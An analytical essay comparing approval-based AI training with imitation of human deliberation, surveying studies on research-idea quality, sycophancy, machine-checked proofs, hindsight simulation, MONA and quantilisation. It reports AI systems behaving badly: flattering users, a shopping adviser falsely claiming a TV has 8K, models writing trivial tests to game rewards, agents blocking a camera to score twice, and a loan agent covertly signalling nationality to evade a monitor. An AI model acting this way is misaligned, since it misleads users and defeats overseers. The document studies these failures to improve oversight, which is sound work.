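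Early failures give some warning, but it is easy to misread. Suppose 3.8% of a system's ideas have failed after one year. This would happen if 40% of them were bad and T were ten years, but also if 5% were bad and T were about eight months. With v = 1.3 and c = 1, the true performance is 0.38 in the first case and 1.19 in the second. The timing of the failures helps to distinguish the two, since about half of the first year's failures would come in the first six months in the first case, and two thirds in the second. However, this test works only if all errors surface at the same rate. If some surface quickly and others slowly, failures will become less frequent after the quick ones even though most of the slow ones are still to come.

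### Research ideas before and after people try them

Two linked experiments have tested whether ideas that impress experts turn out to be good. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 natural language processing researchers each to propose a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 ideas per topic, about 200 of which were not near-duplicates, and ranked them by comparing pairs. Si and colleagues had chosen the ranking method because it was good at predicting which papers a major conference had accepted. The agent was therefore much like a system that produces many ideas and keeps the ones it predicts reviewers will approve of.

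Experts who did not know where the proposals came from rated the AI proposals 5.64 out of 10 for novelty on average, and the human proposals 4.84. The averages for expected effectiveness were 5.47 and 5.13, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts' overall scores correlated strongly with their ratings for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with those for feasibility (0.10). The human proposals were probably not the writers' best, since most of the writers had thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

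Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry out the ideas. They let 43 researchers choose a topic and randomly assigned 24 of them an AI's idea on that topic and 19 a human's. The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments but not the method. Each wrote a short paper, which experts scored without knowing whether the idea came from an AI or a human.

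| Score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but ended up lower on all four. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. None of the final differences was significant when each idea counted once. Some were significant when each of the 181 reviews counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent evidence. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not whether the human ideas were better.

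Part of the fall in scores may be due to luck in the first reviews. The AI ideas that people carried out had an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for the full set of AI ideas, while the human ideas that were carried out scored slightly below the full set of human ideas. Some of that difference probably came from generous or harsh reviews, which a second round of reviewing would tend to correct. But even measured from the averages for the full sets, effectiveness fell by about 1.4 points for the AI ideas and 0.3 for the human ones.

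The reviewers' comments suggest why. They often assumed that a proposed method would work, but could see its results once they read the finished paper. For example, an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic did little better than simply asking it to be empathetic. Another AI proposal had impressed reviewers by planning a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then named this as a weakness. Planned human studies were replaced in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but leaving those six out did not change the conclusions.

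Scores given before the work was done were mostly poor predictors of scores given afterwards. AI ideas rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting afterwards. In the best-of-n model, this would mean that the correlation between approval and quality is near zero or negative, so choosing from more ideas would either not improve quality or make it worse.

The humans in these experiments were individual researchers rather than a deliberating tree, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models. Nobody appears to have repeated the full experiment with a newer model. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) is the closest later test. It gave recent papers to six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models proposed small follow-up experiments, predicted whether each result would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the experiments. Separate AI agents then attempted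 all 415 experiments.

The predictions were somewhat more accurate than those of a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments succeed, with an average squared error of 0.192 compared with 0.240. The rankings were less impressive. The experiment a model ranked highest turned out to be the most valuable of its five 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the model had written down first did about as well. Three models judged the value of the results, and no humans took part for comparison. Newer models can therefore predict some failures before they happen, but it is unknown whether they would do better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiment.

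Unusual ideas, the main advantage approval training offers over HCH, may hold up worst. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals were rated 11 points below human papers overall, whether or not humans had also had a similar idea. But on execution, the gap was 8 points for proposals that resembled a human idea and 15 points for those that didn't.

Automation can shorten the delay. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and runs the code for each idea, so testing an idea takes one training run rather than three months. By repeatedly building on whatever had worked, models raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best solution from a Stanford graduate class given the same assignment. On a second task, the models cut the time needed to train a small language model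 from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human entry took 2.1 minutes. When the researchers trained a model on the results, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it settled on a few that were easy to implement. Quick tests also exist only for some kinds of ideas. Researchers can find out within an afternoon that a new prompt fails, but they can't test a proposal for regulating banks that quickly.

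### A failure that took days to surface

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Among other changes, the training took into account users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this version did well in the company's standard tests and that the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version.

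The delay before discovery, T in the model, was a few days, so the update's false lead hardly lasted. The delay was short because 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and anyone could notice the flattery in a single conversation.

A larger trial before the launch might not have helped, because the trial measured approval, and adding users would only have made that measurement more precise. The useful warning came from a few people who judged the model by a different standard. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches on such evidence even when the numbers look good.

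People mostly hear about the failures that surface soon, so this case does not show that the market corrects such errors quickly in general. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it listed emotional over-reliance among its concerns. A model that made its users slightly more dependent on it each month could have done just as well in the trial, and nobody would have noticed the problem within days.

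### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the opposite extreme, because for some claims there is almost no delay. On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people announce proofs of it every year and almost all are wrong. Experts would normally need months or years to be sure of a long proof. But Alpöge, who had found this 17-million-line proof with Claude, had written it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

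The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after confirming four things:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it carefully.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
- The theorem it proves is that exact statement. Two independent tools compared them.
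- The proof is valid, according to several checking programs that different people had written in different programming languages.

One of these programs checked the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds and another in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (*黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误*, 2026). Days later, the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers (*Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean*, Radar Digital, 2026), and mathematicians accepted it without anyone having found it persuasive.

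A proof checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Unlike human approval, this test doesn't depend on how elegant the proof is, so even a system that searches through a billion proofs won't find a false one that passes.

This also changes how failed attempts affect trust in the successful ones. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each with no progress on its main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) observed that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried without success. A large number of hidden attempts would be a reason for suspicion if a human judged the solutions, but when a proof checker verifies them, failed attempts waste money without making the successful ones less reliable.

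A checker can have bugs, and a strong enough search might find them. Lean's official checker once had a flaw that could have let a false proof through. Its developers fixed the flaw within four hours of its discovery. Several independently written checkers give good protection, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in every one.

Custom-built checkers are riskier. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), AI agents wrote a program to certify bounds on the solutions of optimisation problems and reported success on 269 of 289. A later audit, also by agents, found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the bounds passed a recheck, although none of the others turned out to be false.

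A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what they intended. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how an AI system called Aristotle solved one of Paul Erdős's problems by proving a weaker version than he had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal version until the system proved that version trivially. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that translates whole research papers into Lean. An expert found that 21 of 494 translated items did not match the paper, although the computer had accepted them all.

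Human review does not catch all such mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated the main results of 50 papers by hand and reviewed the translations. AI models then found errors in 11 of the 50. The paper also reports that a public collection of 3,604 formal statements had needed 511 corrections, or about one for every seven statements.

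Errors of this kind can take much longer to discover than an invalid step, and judges could in principle approve a misleading statement just as they approve a misleading essay. But they have far less to check. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to examine one definition that experts already knew well, rather than 17 million lines.

Machine-checked mathematics shows how far a system can go beyond human ideas when errors are found at once. It is not evidence for approval training, because human approval played no part in deciding whether the proofs were correct. But it does weaken the case for HCH in this field, because the main advantage of a careful human tree is that fewer of its ideas are bad, and that matters little when a computer can reject the bad ones in half an hour.

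### Slow correction in human science

In the model, the human tree has a low error rate, but real human institutions do not always have one. In 1879, the English mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found the flaw. In 2015, a large group of psychologists reported on their attempt to repeat 100 published experiments. The original studies had found a statistically significant effect in 97% of cases, but the repeats found one in only 36%. Some of the effects that were not found again may be real but hard to reproduce, but journals had published many findings that were weaker than they looked.

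Even *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in its field, publishes papers with errors. In 7 of the 50 papers from the *Annals* dataset, a theorem was false as stated because an assumption was missing. Most of these omissions were trivial, and a specialist would probably have filled them in without noticing. They are better evidence of how closely people read than of whether the mathematics was sound.

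If the human side is less reliable than assumed, its advantage shrinks and the ranking takes longer to flip. If 30% of the tree's ideas are bad rather than 10%, its true performance falls from 0.80 to 0.40, barely above the approval-trained system's 0.38. The ranking then takes 2.8 T to flip, or nearly 28 years if errors take ten years to surface.

HCH would avoid some weaknesses of human science, because its members have no careers to advance and no reason to hide a failed experiment. But they would still be people reading arguments for an hour at a time, and HCH would give its answer before anyone had acted on it. For eleven years, every mathematician who read Kempe's proof missed its mistake, so copies of those mathematicians could miss a similar one.

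The delay may also grow as AI systems produce more work for people to review. The agents in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* wrote up or sketched 45 potential papers and 8 experimental programmes in a few weeks. The people who ran them estimated that reviewing these full-time, at even three working days per item, would take more than seven months.

If agents kept adding 53 items a month and one person could review seven, the review queue would grow by 46 a month. An item added after a year would wait more than six years for its first human reader. T would then depend more on how long items wait for review than on how hard the errors are to see.

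People under that pressure may approve work they have not read, and an observer can't easily tell such an approval from a careful one. AI systems could do the reviewing instead. Other agents caught every error that the team knew of in its agents' work, including some major ones, before a person looked. But nobody reviewed the same material independently, so it is unclear how many errors both agents and people would have missed. If the reviewing agents share blind spots with the judge that approved the ideas, they will get through the queue without finding the errors that matter most for this comparison.

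## Can approval be made to track later outcomes, and at what cost in performance?

Judges would be harder to mislead if they rated ideas after seeing how they turned out, but they might have to wait a long time. In the stroke-trial example, 1% of a model's proposals rest on a convincing statistical mistake, so a pool of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one. If such mistakes take ten years to discover on average, waiting a year would reveal about a tenth of them and reduce the chance that the pool contains an undiscovered one only to 60%. Waiting twenty years would reduce it to 13%, but no developer can wait that long for a training signal.

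Researchers have tried simulating the outcome so the judge can see it immediately. They have also tried keeping outcomes out of the reward and relying entirely on the judge's forecasts.

### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation". After the AI gives its advice, a simulated user acts on it, a second model predicts what happens next, and only then does the judge give a rating. The method replaces one quantity with another:

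foresight value = expected benefit, given what the person believes after hearing the AI

hindsight value = expected benefit, given what the simulator knows about the world

An AI can raise the foresight value by making people too optimistic. The simulator doesn't receive the conversation as input, so flattering claims don't affect its predictions. To raise the hindsight value, the AI has to lead people to choices that the simulator predicts will turn out better.

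Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping adviser that could see the features of three products, which the customer had to ask about. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. In one case, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest one. Option A ($1,860) and option C ($1,438) had 8K resolution, so A scored 0.77 and C scored 1. The listing for option B ($1,010) gave no resolution, but an adviser trained on immediate ratings claimed that B had 8K, and the customer bought it.

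Training a small Llama model as a shopping adviser on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but true utility fell to −0.71, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. When the judge learned whether the purchase met the customer's requirement before rating the adviser, utility rose to 0.18. It still reached 0.12 when the adviser's own, less accurate model ran the simulation. Restaurant and course advisers showed the same pattern.

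A larger Llama model played the customer, the simulator and the judge, and supplied all 10,000 training comparisons for each task. To check it, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. They also had 200 people shop with the help of finished advisers:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
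| Rating straight after the choice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning whether the product was suitable | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The better adviser received almost as much initial approval as the much worse one, so using hindsight seems to reduce initial approval very little in this setting.

It takes little effort partly because a shop is easy to simulate. The right answer was in a table of product features, whereas a simulator for research ideas would have to predict which experiments will work. If the simulator makes the same statistical mistake as the judge, its simulated follow-up trial will confirm the flawed proposal.

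Liang and colleagues argue that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulator's errors, because those errors don't depend on what the AI tells the user. But the AI can still benefit from them. If the simulator wrongly predicts that one brand never breaks down, training will reward the AI for steering customers towards that brand.

A judge may also see too little of the outcome. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the adviser trained with hindsight mentioned only a $950 model, although a $770 model also had them. The simulated outcome showed no problem because the $950 model had adjustable racks. Omissions like this are hard to catch because the judge would need to see what would have happened if the customer had chosen differently.

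Longer-term effects are harder still. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight covering N steps brings the judge's comparisons close to those of someone who saw everything. The largest difference that hindsight can miss, as a share of the largest possible difference between two outcomes, is:

γᴺ⁺¹

Here γ is the weight of each step's consequences relative to those of the step before. If consequences lose 10% of their importance each month, a year of hindsight can miss up to 25% of the largest possible difference, and if they lose only 1% a month, up to 88%. Hindsight is therefore least effective at catching the slow failures that make approval training look better than it is.

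### Rewarding forecasts instead of outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, excludes outcomes from the reward. David Lindner explained on AXRP that the aim is to prevent bad behaviour even if nobody notices it.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise:

reward for this step + expected total of all later rewards

MONA replaces the second term:

reward for this step + the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be

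The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the agent goes on to do. An agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer beforehand. If a step helps in a way the overseer does not foresee, the agent gets no extra reward for it.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model checked whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's score was the share of these tests it passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. It earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

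MONA used exactly the same scores, but success in the second step no longer affected how the model learned to write tests. The measured reward was lower and the programs did better on the thorough tests. A developer who could see only the measured reward would have chosen the worse system. (The researchers had told the model to write incorrect programs, so that training would have something to improve. That may have affected what it learned.)

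How much performance MONA gives up depends on what it is compared with. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA does at least as well as perfectly imitating an expert if the forecasts of what the expert would achieve after each possible step are correct. Suppose HCH's own analysis of the stroke trial would be worth 5. A model suggests checking whether the drug merely delayed strokes, and HCH correctly forecasts that an analysis starting from there would be worth 7. A model that copies HCH gets 5, while MONA gets 7. But if HCH overestimated the value of a bad suggestion, MONA could do worse than copying.

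MONA would probably miss strategies as surprising as AlphaGo's move 37, which ordinary reinforcement learning can find. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose failures do limited damage, but think it may become necessary for systems far more capable than people.

MONA also does not prevent single steps that fool the overseer, such as a flattering answer. RLHF is already short-sighted in that it usually rates one answer at a time. MONA would not have prevented the shopping adviser's lie about 8K resolution, which was a single-step failure. Farquhar and colleagues would rely on other methods to improve how each step is judged.

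MONA therefore depends heavily on the quality of the forecasts. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) began to test this. Camera Dropbox is a small grid game in which an agent should push one block into a hole, but can cheat by blocking a camera's view and scoring twice. According to the data released with the original study, agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. Agents trained by MONA with perfect approval never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

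The perfect approval came from a policy that already played the game properly, which a real overseer would not have. Heath replaced this approval with two simple classifiers trained on examples to estimate the chances of intended behaviour and of cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath's best agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings in the pilot had only one run, so the gap between 99.9% and 11.9% is not a reliable measure of how much learned approval reduces performance. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that rarely achieves anything has few chances to cheat. Longer training might have produced a useful agent or one that cheats.

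### Why the two remedies conflict

Hindsight makes a judge's verdict depend more on what happens, while MONA makes it depend less. Under MONA the judge only forecasts results, so a confident false claim can fool them. Hindsight protects against this by showing the judge the results, but an agent can then fool the judge by influencing how those results look, which MONA protects against.

For example, suppose an AI recommends that a hospital adopt a new drug and a new way of counting strokes that leaves out mild ones. Two years later, the hospital records fewer strokes, and a judge who sees those figures approves of the whole plan. A judge assessing the counting rule in advance would have had no reason to approve of it.

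Farquhar and colleagues produced this failure in an experiment on loans. An agent rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten text. The data were biased so that nationality perfectly predicted the "correct" decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality covertly through its tone. It described the same finances as a "very low debt-to-income ratio" for a Welsh applicant and "very little disposable income" for an English one. With MONA, the agent performed about as well as possible without using nationality.

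In the next experiment, approval depended on results. A fixed copy of the model read each rewritten application and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to signal nationality through tone, even though it was still optimising only one step at a time.

In this experiment the approval came from a trial run, not from the agent's own later decisions, so simulating the future does not by itself remove the conflict. The shopping adviser had fewer opportunities to exploit its simulation, because the outcome the customer cared about was whether a television had a certain resolution, and nothing the adviser said could change the resolution. In the loan experiment, the score rewarded something that the overseer wanted to forbid. Simulated hindsight works best where the judge can recognise a good outcome and the AI cannot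 influence the measurement.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval from safest to most dangerous:

1. The overseer forecasts whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task.
2. The overseer forecasts whether it would help if the AI finished the task.
3. A more capable forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and looks at the result.
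5. The AI finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The AI finishes the task in the real world.

They expect the second to be best in many cases. It lets the AI use abilities the overseer lacks, provided the overseer can see why the step helps. The third could reward ideas the overseer would have missed, but it brings back some of the danger. Traders betting on the loan decisions might notice the nationality hidden in the agent's tone and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then see a good forecast and unknowingly reward the trick.

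Liang and colleagues' method is closest to the fourth, with a simulated customer finishing the task. Farquhar and colleagues think that combining forecasts with better oversight of each step will be safer for future superhuman systems. That seems right when an AI has many chances to arrange its own results. For one-off advice that can be clearly tested later, hindsight addresses the more pressing problem.

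### Training on experimental results

AI research produces real outcomes quickly, so developers can sometimes use those instead of simulating or guessing. Si and colleagues built a system that writes and runs the code for each idea. On one task, training a small language model, each experiment takes 25 minutes. How well this works depends heavily on how the developer uses the results.

In the evolutionary version, the language model receives earlier ideas and their scores. It combines the ideas that beat the starting code and also proposes ideas unlike any so far. Three rounds of 80 ideas from GPT-5 did clearly better than the best of 240 independent ideas, so the earlier results helped the model generate better ideas as well as select among them. Over ten rounds, though, only Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off. These models date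 from 2025, and later ones may keep improving for longer.

The other version used the results as rewards to train an open model, Qwen3-30B. On a mathematics task, the average accuracy achieved by its ideas rose from 25% to 34%, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the language-model task, its ideas became much less varied. Two stock changes, one of which was averaging several saved versions of the model, accounted for 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 after 68 rounds.

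This probably happened because ambitious ideas often failed to run. Failed experiments scored zero, and Si and colleagues found that ideas the model had reasoned about for longer led to working experiments less often. The model learned to reason for less time and propose simpler changes. The researchers briefly tried rewarding longer reasoning and penalising similar ideas, but neither clearly helped.

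In the best-of-n model, training can raise the average quality of ideas while lowering the quality of the best one. Suppose it raises the average by half a standard deviation but halves the spread. A user who takes a single idea gains 0.5 on average. A researcher who can test 100 ideas and keep the best gets an average of 0.5 + 2.51/2 ≈ 1.8, compared with 2.5 before training. With these numbers, the untrained model is better for anyone who can test four or more ideas. This matters for the comparison with HCH because approval training's main advantage is supposed to come from finding rare good ideas.

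Experiments also measure only what someone has chosen to measure. During early development, some ideas gave the language model access to the words it was supposed to predict, which raised its score without improving the model. Si and colleagues stopped this by making each trained model predict the text one token at a time in its final test. They did not test whether the winning ideas work on larger models or other data. An idea could therefore pass its 25-minute test and still fail much later, after a developer has used it in an expensive training run.

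### Using an imitation of HCH as the judge

Where no quick test exists, developers could improve the judge instead. Hubinger suggested a frozen imitation of HCH, which could score a second model's proposals, including ones HCH would not have thought of, and could also judge debates.

This should make forecasts more accurate than a single overseer's. It could also avoid some of the danger of a prediction market. Someone in the tree who noticed that a loan summary hinted at nationality could report the hint, whereas a trader would bet on it.

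Judging plans before anyone carries them out also helps guard against manipulation. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, an essay that draws on Abram Demski's work, explains that an AI that maximises a person's future approval might plan to brainwash that person. If the person's present judgment decides between plans, that plan scores badly because nobody has brainwashed them yet.

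But the essay also raises two problems. An AI may consider billions of plans, so developers need a learned substitute for the person, and the substitute will sometimes be wrong. The substitute also limits the AI to what the person can understand. For example, an engineer AI might have a brilliant idea that involves a phenomenon it has discovered. A copy of its supervisor's judgment would have no basis for approving the idea, because the supervisor has never heard of the phenomenon.

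An imitation of HCH would partly relieve the second problem, because the members of the tree can divide up a long explanation. One commenter on the essay similarly suggested rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated person understands well enough to repeat the experiments. That helps with any discovery that people can learn in stages, unless each stage takes longer than a member of the tree has.

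The first problem may be worse for an imitation of HCH than for HCH itself. The imitation learns from people's answers to ordinary questions, but the second model will search for unusual answers that the imitation overrates. Gao and colleagues' reward models failed in this way. Freezing the imitation keeps it from drifting, but also from learning to rate those answers correctly. Developers could retrain it with examples of such answers, but only those that someone has noticed.

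Hubinger has also suggested training one model on both signals at once. Two human-and-model teams would debate, and the model would learn partly from who won and partly by copying the teams' answers. Developers could gradually reduce the weight on winning to zero, so that training ends with imitation alone. The reward might then help the model learn faster, but the final target would again be HCH. Any gain would be mostly in training competitiveness, unless the people picked up new ideas from the debates and kept using them.

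A reward for winning and a reward for copying people's moves also favour different advice whenever people don't follow advice exactly. Suppose a model advises a rock-paper-scissors player who dislikes paper and plays rock a third of the time when told to play paper. To make the player's moves evenly balanced, the model should recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. But if it copies those balanced moves, it will recommend each move a third of the time, and the player will then play rock 44% of the time and paper only 22%.

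### Limiting how far the search can go

Developers could instead let the model search, but keep it close to the answers people would give. Quantilisation picks at random from the best-rated share s of ordinary answers, so no answer becomes more than 1/s times as common as before.

Suppose the ordinary answers come from an imitation of HCH, and one in 1,000 is a convincing mistake that the judge rates very highly. If the model picks from the 1% of answers the judge rates highest, at most one pick in ten will be such a mistake. Under the assumptions of the stroke example, with a correlation of 0.5 between approval and quality, the average pick would be about one standard deviation better than HCH's average answer. Imitation helps make this improvement possible by keeping the mistakes rare.

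The same limit applies to brilliant answers. A program picking from the top 1% of human moves would play move 37, a one-in-ten-thousand choice for a human, at most once in a hundred times, even if its judge correctly rated it the best move on the board. To allow the move half the time, the program would have to pick from the top 0.02%. A mistake that people make once in ten thousand times could then also occur half the time if the judge rated it highly enough.

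Developers more often limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained model and the original. This gives weaker protection because it limits the average change across all answers, not the change in each one. Choosing the best of 100 answers produces a divergence of about 3.6 and makes no answer more than 100 times as common as before. But a model trained with a limit of 3.6 could give an answer that was originally one in a million about 30% of the time, if its other answers stayed in the same proportions to one another.

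Farquhar and colleagues point out that divergence isn't directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. A harmless change of style may cause much more divergence than a single false figure. They also note that the right limit on divergence is hard to set if the overseer can't tell when the model has started to exploit the judge. Quantilisation has the same difficulty, and it also requires developers to choose a suitable set of ordinary answers to pick from.

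Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes a way to limit the AI's search without choosing a numerical limit. Arthur, the AI, must convince an evaluator, Eva, that he is Hugh, the human. If Eva is capable enough to recognise a catastrophic action, she will know that Hugh would not have taken it, so Arthur has a reason to avoid it. Most of Arthur's actions would go ahead unchecked. Occasionally, at random or when another system suspected a mistake, everything would pause while Hugh worked out his own action for comparison. This would save a great deal of human time, but Arthur would still be limited to methods he shares with Hugh.

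William Saunders would train AI systems to imitate people wherever people can solve a problem by dividing it up, and use approval only for the rest. That would leave fewer questions on which training could exploit the judge's weaknesses. But people would tend not to know how to approach the remaining questions, such as how to split up problems better than any human does. Approval training has the most to offer on those questions, but its judges are also least likely to notice mistakes there.
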